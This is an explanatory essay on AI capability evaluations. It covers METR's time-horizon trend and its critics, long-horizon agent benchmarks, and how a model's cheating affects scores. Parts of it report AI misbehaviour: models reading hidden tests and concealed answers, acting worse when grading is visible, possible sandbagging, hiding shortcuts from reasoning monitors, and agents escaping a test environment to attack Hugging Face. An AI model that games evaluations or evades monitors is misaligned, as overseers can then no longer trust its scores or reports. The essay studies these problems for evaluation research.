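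Adding more long tasks made the estimates tighter. For Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The estimates soon became less certain again as models improved, because placing the curve's 50% point requires tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Lee reports that its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". The estimate also depended on the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mainly because the model had done so well on RE-Bench. For most models, the public tasks make little difference.

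When METR added an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. METR had run out of tasks that were hard enough, though the method still worked.

Forecasters had not expected this so soon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes predicting early in 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 came out shortly afterwards with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, half her central forecast. Cotra doesn't take that estimate literally, for the reasons above.

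### The November 2026 update

METR responded to saturation with a second generation of tasks, TH2, which includes some that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses these tasks to estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. A naive extrapolation reaches 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks, in July 2027. Models did worse on the costlier tasks, and 200-hour projects tend to cost a lot, so there is reason to be careful with the extrapolation.

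The interval is wider than it looks. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. One that doubles every 2.1 months grows more than fiftyfold, and one that doubles every 4.9 months grows between five and six times. To see what this does to the date, let D be the doubling time and h the horizon today. The wait until the horizon reaches 200 hours is

D × log₂(200 / h).

July 2027 is eight months after the update, which is 2.2 doublings at 3.6 months each. Working backwards, that implies a horizon of about 43 hours in November 2026. Keeping this starting point and changing only the doubling time gives the following dates:

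| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon reaches 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 52 times | April 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | July 2027 |
| 4.9 months | 5.5 times | October 2027 |
| 7 months (the 2019–2025 trend) | 3.3 times | March 2028 |

The whole 95% interval covers only about six months of arrival dates. Even with the old seven-month doubling time, a trend starting from 43 hours would reach that task length before the range of dates the first paper gave for a slightly shorter task. This is because growth since that paper has been faster than the old trend, so the starting point is much higher.

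The starting horizon is uncertain. If the true horizon in November was half of 43 hours, every date in the table slips by one doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to test how much uncertainty about the human times affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If the human times for all tasks were off in the same direction by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 up or down. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that moves the 200-hour date by more than four months either way, a larger shift than the uncertainty about the doubling time causes.

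Checking the prediction will also be hard. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take 200 hours would require 18,000 hours of expert work, about seven times the 2,529 hours used for the entire first paper. METR will probably have to rely on estimated lengths for most such tasks, as it did for 26 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1.

### Whose hours?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR bases its results on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers", and that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. The sample is small. The first paper used over 800 timed attempts, but 249 were on tasks of 30 seconds or less. On the longer tasks, people made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286, or between three and four successes per task that METR timed. The sample is also unusual, since most of the testers had attended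 one of the world's top 100 universities and they had about five years of relevant experience on average.

Witkin's objection is strong against a claim like "this model can do 12 hours of work" but much weaker against the claim that horizons are doubling every few months. If the testers all took twice as long as the typical professional, every horizon would come out twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. For a similar reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one model. A suite of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises the estimates for all models together.

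A bias that grows with task length could still affect the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the longest tasks would have taken an ordinary professional longer than the recorded times, and horizons have been growing faster than METR reports. METR hasn't published the data needed to check. Ignoring failed human attempts has a more predictable effect. Someone who gives up after ten hours shows that a task is long, but METR's average excludes that time. Counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

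The biggest correction shortens METR's time horizons, because its human testers come to each task without any background on it. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors, who also lacked this background, took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. AI agents did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

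A 16-hour horizon, measured with outsiders, might therefore correspond to between 53 minutes and about three hours of work by someone who knows the project well. METR accepts this, and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours. For a company choosing between its own engineer and an agent for a task, the relevant figure is the time it would take someone who knows the project, though this would be less relevant if agents could learn a project as well as an employee does.

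### The shape of the curve

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's assumption of a logistic curve, which means that each extra task a new model solves multiplies its horizon by a roughly constant factor. METR also mostly adds models that it expects to advance the frontier, and developers are trying hard to improve at this sort of task, so the essay concludes that a steady doubling time is nearly a tautology.

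METR measures task length on a logarithmic scale, and its tasks range from one second to many hours, so steady gains in the share of tasks solved will look like steady doublings. But nothing in the formula makes models solve more tasks each year, or makes them improve at an even pace. If progress had stalled in 2025, the trend line would have gone flat. The logarithmic scale counts going from one hour to two as the same amount of progress as going from ten hours to twenty. That choice is open to question, and it matters for anyone extending the line beyond the tasks METR has tested.

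METR found that the curve's fit is very sensitive to occasional failures on very easy tasks. A few such failures make a model's curve shallower, which raises its 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and increase the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full, a fivefold gap between the two horizons would shrink to less than twofold.

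### Is half the time good enough?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is far too low a bar. He says reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and a chart of what models can do half the time doesn't address it. He also disagrees that Mythos Preview "broke" the chart, since models still have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks if the bar is 80% or 95% success.

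The 80% horizon has more room to grow than the 50% horizon before it exceeds the range that METR's suite covers. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, well within that range. METR has also looked at higher success rates, but says it doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require a great many very short tasks, and a handful of broken ones would ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99%.

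METR's main reply is that the two trends have nearly the same slope. In the first paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. If that continues, requiring more reliability delays the date at which models reach a given task length but doesn't change the trend. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling the 80% horizon reaches any given length about eight months after the 50% horizon. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, the 95% horizon would be about one-thirtieth as long as the 50% horizon and would lag it by a year and a half. Marcus can correctly answer that nobody has measured the curve at that level of reliability. METR only expects the trend at higher levels to be similar.

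Reliability matters more when failure has worse consequences. A researcher who can quickly see that an agent's code doesn't work loses a little time and some compute. If a failure is hard to spot or does lasting harm, even 80% reliability may be useless. Most tasks in METR's suite are of the first kind, and METR describes them as unpunishing.

Marcus also points out that the chart covers only software, and that an engineer's real job may involve projects lasting months or years. METR agrees that the horizon doesn't carry over directly to other work. In other fields, it has found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The shortest of those horizons would matter at least as much for AGI as the longest.

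### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin also objects that the tasks are contrived, citing the first paper's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. No task involves working or competing with other agents. Few require the model to be careful with a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake.

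Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks against 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation was new or kept changing while the agent worked. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but performance on the messier half improved at a similar rate over time, with no sign of levelling off. This is some evidence that realism lowers performance without changing how fast it improves, though even the messier tasks could be scored by a program. METR later found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

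In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies to argue that the gap is now enormous. Naam estimates that on real work, agents succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's horizons, as projected from a general index of model ability, are 33 and 41 times longer. These are extrapolations, not METR measurements, so some of the gap may come from the projection. The difference between outsiders and maintainers could explain much of the rest. Adjusting for it would reduce OpenAI's factor of 33 to less than 2 if the difference is 18-fold, or to nearly 7 if it is fivefold.

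A constant 33-fold gap would again mean only a delay, in this case of about 18 months (five doublings at the current pace). Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because the length of tasks OpenAI's agents can do with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows fast improvement on longer tasks. The success rate on two- to four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But if Naam is right, extending METR's line gives the date when models can do 200-hour benchmark tasks and is little help in predicting when they can do 200-hour projects.

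### Asking models for judgement

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, drawn from the kind of work that automating AI research would require.

In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's own staff do similar work. The designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring, think of a task that would reveal it, and foresee how a model could get a good score without having it. A clearly written, technically sound design can still be pointless, for instance because every current model would pass.

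Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's employees did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if the bar is a minimum standard of competence and a useful evaluation is one that METR would want to run. In that case, models have learned to produce respectable proposals, but not ones that an expert would act on. If the bar was meant to mark usefulness, the two statements conflict, and one can conclude at most that the designs got much better within a year and that the best are marginal.

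The result would be easier to interpret with a human baseline. Experts also have many ideas that are not useful, and if METR's researchers scored their colleagues' proposals without knowing who wrote them, some would surely fail. A model whose ideas never succeed is far behind a person whose ideas succeed one time in three, but not clearly behind one whose ideas succeed one time in fifty. The scores also reflect what one organisation finds useful, which is a reasonable standard for a first test, though other evaluators might prefer different designs.

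In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Grading tests one half of taste, telling good ideas from bad ones, without requiring the model to come up with any. Philosophy suits this test because there is no answer key to memorise and no program can check the result. But experts disagree about which arguments are good, so a model could lose marks for a defensible minority view.

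These tasks come much closer to testing research taste than the time horizon does, but they provide much less data. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations, was not surprised that models fell short on them, and said much more work was needed. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. One difficulty is that experts' idea of a good design may change as the models improve.

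## The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a time horizon for it. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating. METR (2026) gives three results from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
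| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At the latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, that is more than 16 months of progress.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Sol, for example, got information about hidden tests and found concealed code that contained the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold, though METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects the rate. The gap between scores under the usual rule and scores with cheating allowed was smaller for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation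 Code*, an AI-generated news report credited to Smith, gives that model's scores as 5.7 hours and 13 hours, respectively.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI could also review the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

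### An example with ten tasks

Suppose a test has two tasks at each of five lengths: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. A model honestly solves both one-hour tasks, both two-hour tasks and one four-hour task. It fails the other four-hour task and one eight-hour task without cheating. It cheats on the other eight-hour task and both 16-hour tasks.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we can fix the steepness of the success curve at 0.6 per doubling, as in the earlier example. The best-fitting horizon is then the one at which the predicted chances of success add up to the actual number of successes.

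If cheating counts as failure, the model has five successes in ten tasks, and the horizon is 4 hours. Leaving out the three cheated tasks gives five successes in seven and a horizon of 7.7 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model has eight successes in ten, and the horizon is 25 hours, which is longer than any task in the set.

Now suppose that better models honestly solve the tasks this one failed, but still cheat on the same three:

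| Honest failures left | Cheating counts as failure | Cheated tasks left out | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (4 and 8 hours) | 4 hours | 7.7 hours | 25 hours |
| One (8 hours) | 6.9 hours | 23 hours | 70 hours |
| None | 12.5 hours | no upper limit | no upper limit |

The gap widens because only failures limit the estimate. When few honest failures remain, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on how the cheated tasks are scored. If there are no honest failures, the horizon is finite only if cheating counts as failure.

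Sol's results have the same problem because excluding the runs in which it cheated left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The interval around the 71-hour estimate therefore extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

### What the model could have done honestly

Counting cheating as failure amounts to assuming that the model could not have done the task honestly. Sol may have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on, so if METR caught all the cheating, 11.3 hours is probably too low as an estimate of its skill. The figure is a better guide to how useful Sol would be, since an employer gets nothing from faked work.

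Counting cheating as success assumes that the model would have succeeded honestly whenever it cheated. METR's task lengths don't measure the skill it may take to find a flaw in a test, since a task that takes a person 16 hours to do properly might take minutes to fake.

Leaving out the runs where the model cheated means assuming that, without cheating, it would have done about as well on them as on its other runs of similar length. This assumption is too generous if models mostly cheat when they are stuck, but more reasonable if they cheat wherever they can, however hard the task is for them.

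An evaluator could get a result closer to the model's ability without cheating by closing the loophole and running the task again, or by telling the model more firmly not to cheat. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety says that instructions like "Do your own work" sometimes help. The new result would not be strictly comparable with the scores of earlier models that faced the original task.

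METR's usual rule also makes comparisons between models depend on both skill and honesty. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Sol could trail Mythos partly because it cheats more. Likewise, a model that stops cheating on tasks it could do anyway gets a longer time horizon without becoming more capable.

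The choice of scoring rule matters for the trend because cheating rates vary widely. On CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's test of how often models cheat, rates ran from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan on which Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%. The two figures for Opus 5.5 show how much the rate depends on the situations testers choose. If the newest models do cheat less, the scoring rule will matter less for them.

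### Memorised answers and familiar tasks

A score can mislead even if the model breaks no rules during the test. If the test's questions or answers were in its training data, which is called contamination, the model may remember a solution instead of working it out. Faulty questions sometimes expose contamination. Understanding AI reports that 6.5% of MMLU questions are faulty, so a model scoring 98% would have to match the answer key on at least two-thirds of the faulty questions, which would be hard without having seen the key.

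Long tasks rarely allow such a clear check. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon drops 40% when METR's public tasks are excluded, which could mean that the model had seen solutions to them, or just that it had practiced more on that kind of machine-learning problem.

Practice is legitimate and produces real skill, but the skill may be narrow. *How to game the METR plot* points out that developers can buy training tasks resembling METR's from specialist suppliers, and that OpenAI has openly targeted cybersecurity and machine-learning engineering, which make up most of the tasks in the range that mattered when the essay appeared. That range had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon. In the ten-task example, one extra honest success raised it from 4 hours to 6.9. The model would have improved at that task, but the longer horizon might not reflect progress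 in other kinds of work.

### Models that recognise a test

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, while alignment evaluations measure whether it behaves as its developers intend. For a November 2026 note, *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to explore 36 capability evaluations and 19 alignment evaluations. According to the summary in METR's *Notas de investigación*, recent models are increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often by detecting that an environment looks fake or that a task is a honeypot, a temptation planted to test whether the model will misbehave.

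A model that can tell alignment tests from capability tests could behave well in alignment tests and still cheat in capability tests. Evaluators therefore need to check capability runs for cheating even when the alignment results are good.

More realistic settings help only partly. The Frontier AI Trends Report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that better scaffolding mostly removed clues in the environment, but models could still reliably identify alignment tests when asked, because the tasks themselves still contained clues. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

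A model can behave worse when it recognises a test. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary version where nothing suggested hacking, benchmarks or grading. When the researchers said they would grade it and left a grader in plain view, it did things it otherwise refused to do. A model may therefore cheat more on a benchmark with visible grading than in ordinary work.

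OpenAI found a milder version of this. Models that often reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing them.

A model could also recognise a capability test and do badly on purpose, which would make its score too low. METR looks for signs of both this and cheating, partly by reading what models write as they work.

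### What written reasoning leaves out

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning too.

The method is limited because a model's written reasoning does not always reveal how the model reached its answer, and training can make it less revealing, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

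*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related wording, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the signs in its solutions, 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who searched only for suspicious wording would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had risen by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not produce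 any released model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Cheating that METR's reviewers miss is scored as honest success. If they missed one of the three cheated tasks in the ten-task example, the horizon under the usual rule would rise from 4 hours to 6.9. For this reason METR praises OpenAI for not training against its models' reasoning, and finds it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly. METR would worry more if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

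Hiding may be harder on difficult work. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* summarises Google's finding that its model can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, but does worse on hard tasks when it tries to. That is encouraging for tests with long, hard tasks, though it may not last. In the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model evades such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests.

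### Precautions and their costs

Evaluators can keep the grader and the answers out of the model's reach, ideally on a separate machine. This takes engineering work, and the Sol evaluation showed that hiding a test suite inside the environment is not enough. Keeping the tests out of reach also stops an honest agent from using them to find its mistakes, as a programmer normally would. Poor work can also pass a secure grader. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

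Keeping the tasks unpublished and using research questions whose answers have not yet been published both protect against contamination. But outsiders can't inspect unpublished tasks for errors or repeat the evaluation. To keep its tasks private, METR also has to find companies that will run open models for it without keeping any of the data. These measures don't prevent a developer from training on similar tasks.

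The most laborious precaution is to read the runs. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000, and even at 20 minutes each, one person would need more than eight working weeks to read them all. METR instead uses language models, keyword searches and some manual checking to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Unflagged cheating stays in the score. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. More staff would help, but Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers.

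Larger investigations already depend on AI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). A three-person team investigated for METR and found that reading everything by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have caught a lie.

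## Runs of millions of tokens in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

METR marks each run as a success or a failure, so an agent that fails just before the end of a long task scores the same as one that never gets started. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) gives partial credit instead. It has 46 tasks in nine categories, ranging from software engineering and climate analysis to games such as chess. Many tasks start with a broken data-processing project, which the agent has to repair through a terminal by typing commands, editing files and running scripts.

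The team tested 17 models. The average run took 88.9 minutes, 239 episodes (rounds of issuing commands and reading the output) and 9.8 million tokens, or about 41,000 tokens per episode. Most of those tokens are probably repeated text, because the count includes everything the model reads, and agents usually reread much of their session in every episode.

### A legal task from start to grade

In the task apex-law433-matter, the agent acts as outside counsel in four legal matters. It has about 600 documents and must work through 70 stages, submitting answers that a program can mark. The time limit is 90 minutes, an average of about 77 seconds per stage.

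When the agent stops or runs out of time, a grading program examines the files and answers it has left behind. The program gives each subtask k a score r_k between 0 and 1, and the reward for the run is the weighted average

R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K).

The weights are equal unless the designers wanted the final goal to count for more. A run solves the task if R is at least 0.95. If all 70 stages counted equally, the agent would need to get at least 67 right.

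Seven models stopped with R between 0.80 and 0.87 (56 to 61 stages, on the same assumption), each with about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues call this a "false finish" and blame weak checking, because the agents treated the task as finished without looking for remaining mistakes. That may be right, but it is odd that seven models had such similar scores. They may all have got the same hard questions wrong, in which case rechecking might not have helped, or some answers in the key may be debatable. Comparing which stages each model missed would help to distinguish these explanations.

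In the repair tasks, the tests the agent can see cover file formats and a few easy examples. Most of the credit depends on hidden cases with harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values or rotated images. An agent that fixes only the visible errors therefore gets a low score.

### Scores and timeouts

Grok 4.5 did best, and the average model solved only 6.4% of the tasks. These are some of the results:

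| Model | Tasks solved, of 46 | Tokens per task | Episodes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 | 8.9 million | 197 | $11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 4.3 million | 214 | $21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 4.2 million | 208 | $21 |
| MiniMax M3 | 3 | 20.2 million | 314 | $6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 10.9 million | 302 | $26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 10.3 million | 188 | $10 |

These counts leave out a good deal of partial progress. Across all models, 50 runs solved their task and another 90 came close, with rewards between 0.75 and 0.95. Kimi K2.6 solved no tasks but had five of these near-misses, one with a reward of 0.94.

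Li and colleagues sorted 660 unsuccessful runs by how they ended. In 79% of them the agent was still working when the 90-minute limit ran out, and in 19% it stopped by itself. The runs that timed out were mostly far from finished, with average rewards between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. The researchers conclude that agents can take many correct actions in a row but can't reliably turn them into a finished product in time.

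The time limit affects this conclusion. While building the benchmark, the team repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro for 90 minutes and adjusted the tasks until they were challenging. Tasks adjusted this way will produce many timeouts, and the scores don't show what the same agents could do in a day.

### Is a long task more than many short ones?

An agent could do badly on long tasks just because they offer more chances to fail. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of getting through n steps is then

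pⁿ.

To have an even chance of completing 239 steps, an agent needs a success rate per step, p, of 0.5^(1/239), or about 99.7%. Its chance of finishing is 9% if p is 99% and 79% if p is 99.9%.

If an agent's error rate per step is ε, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can finish at those odds. On this account, falling error rates alone could explain the steady doublings in METR's time horizons, and long tasks would measure the same ability as short ones, only more sensitively.

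A constant error rate would make a model's 80% horizon about a third as long as its 50% horizon, but METR found it to be only a sixth to a quarter as long. Success therefore falls off more gradually with task length than a constant error rate predicts. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty.

The formula also leaves out the ability to notice and fix mistakes, which is most of what makes someone good at long projects. An agent that goes wrong at 5% of its steps has an even chance of succeeding over 239 steps if it catches and repairs 94% of its errors. With an error rate of 1%, it needs to repair only 71%. Checking work can therefore matter more than getting it right the first time, though checking is much harder when feedback comes late, as it does in running a company.

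Changing plan doesn't fit the formula either. An agent can carry out all 239 steps of a bad plan correctly and achieve nothing, while another might waste 50 steps, abandon its plan and succeed. Errors also aren't really independent, since a mistake in a shared file can break everything that depends on that file.

### Comparing a task with its parts

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to find out whether a long task is harder than its parts. Evaluators split the task into stages that a program can check. They start the agent at each stage with the earlier work already done correctly, and measure its chance of success there, q_i. If every stage is necessary and the stages follow a fixed order, the predicted chance of completing the whole task is

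P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n.

The evaluators then let the same agent, with the same tools and instructions, attempt the whole task from the beginning. The "horizon residual" compares the prediction with the observed success rate:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed).

Suppose a coding agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when it starts from clean code. The predicted rate of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent completes all four in 41% of its full runs, the length of the task has added only extra chances to fail. If it completes them in only 10% of runs, about a quarter of the predicted rate, the residual is 1.41. The residual can also be negative, for instance if the agent learns something from the first repair that helps with the second.

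Peng and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and found no study that carries out the whole procedure. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks that compare clean starts with continuous work. In ChainSWE, agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when all the earlier ones had been fixed correctly, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Almost half of the later failures in the continuous runs (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems could fix from a clean start. This is good evidence that an agent's earlier work can make the rest of a job harder.

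Even a large residual wouldn't explain the shortfall. The agent might have damaged the code, lost track of the goal in a long transcript, or failed to recover from an early mistake. The trouble may also have begun before the stage where performance drops. The cause is similarly unclear in SWE-Marathon, another coding benchmark. None of the 71 runs in which the agent replaced part of its history with a summary succeeded, against 8.9% of the others. The summaries may have lost something important, or the runs that needed them may already have been going badly. Evaluators could test this by running the same tasks with and without summaries.

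The way evaluators divide the task also affects the prediction. An agent that starts at the third stage doesn't have to work out that there is a third stage, which may have been the hardest part. The prediction will then be too optimistic, and the residual will partly reflect the agent's difficulty in breaking down the problem. Peng and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable divisions and drawing a conclusion only if all of them support it.

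Nobody has published such a comparison for Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. Its subtask scores show how far agents got, but they all come from continuous runs. The legal task shows why a comparison is needed. Even if its 70 stages were independent, an agent would need 99% accuracy at each to have a 50% chance of getting them all right.

### Where agents break down

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made tasks longer to see when agents started to fail. They define a task's length as the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, has a length of eight, even if a real agent makes mistakes and takes more actions. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and tested agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

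In all four settings, success held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply, very early on websites and later in operating systems and databases. A constant error rate would instead make success fall fastest at the start, in percentage points. The delayed drop suggests that later steps are harder, either because the agent's history interferes with its work or because longer tasks contain more difficult work. It's hard to tell which without measuring the stages separately.

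An AI judge sorted the failures into seven types. Planning errors and memory failures were prominent. In one example, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables. Much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes deleting an index on them, although the instruction is still in its transcript. The judge agreed well with a human expert on 40 failed runs, but such labels describe a failure without proving what caused it.

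Wang and colleagues doubt that stronger base models alone will solve these problems and recommend better planning and memory systems. Their evidence comes from 2025 models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, so the lengths at which agents break down have probably changed a lot since then.

### How success depends on the budget

The evaluator decides how long an agent can keep working. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench limits time, which gives faster models an advantage. Other evaluators limit tokens or money. A low limit of any kind makes a model look less able than it is, because the run may end before the model finds a solution it would otherwise have reached.

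*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by plotting the share of runs that had reached a correct answer against the number of tokens used. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points across six models. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. The sample had only 12 problems, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

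The gains on other benchmarks are hard to compare directly, because the budgets rose by different factors. The last column adjusts for this by assuming that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points:

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Raised to | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (shorter terminal tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
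| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench seems to gain little, but its budget grew by less than half. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that returns to extra tokens diminish and eventually level off, but that the largest useful token budget has grown over time. A fixed limit can therefore hide more and more of the progress between generations of models. Raising the limit helps only if agents use the extra tokens, and some stop with much of their budget unused.

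A large budget can also inflate a model's score by letting it guess repeatedly. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run and counted a run as successful if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. A model can improve its score this way without planning, by trying another answer each time it is told one is wrong.

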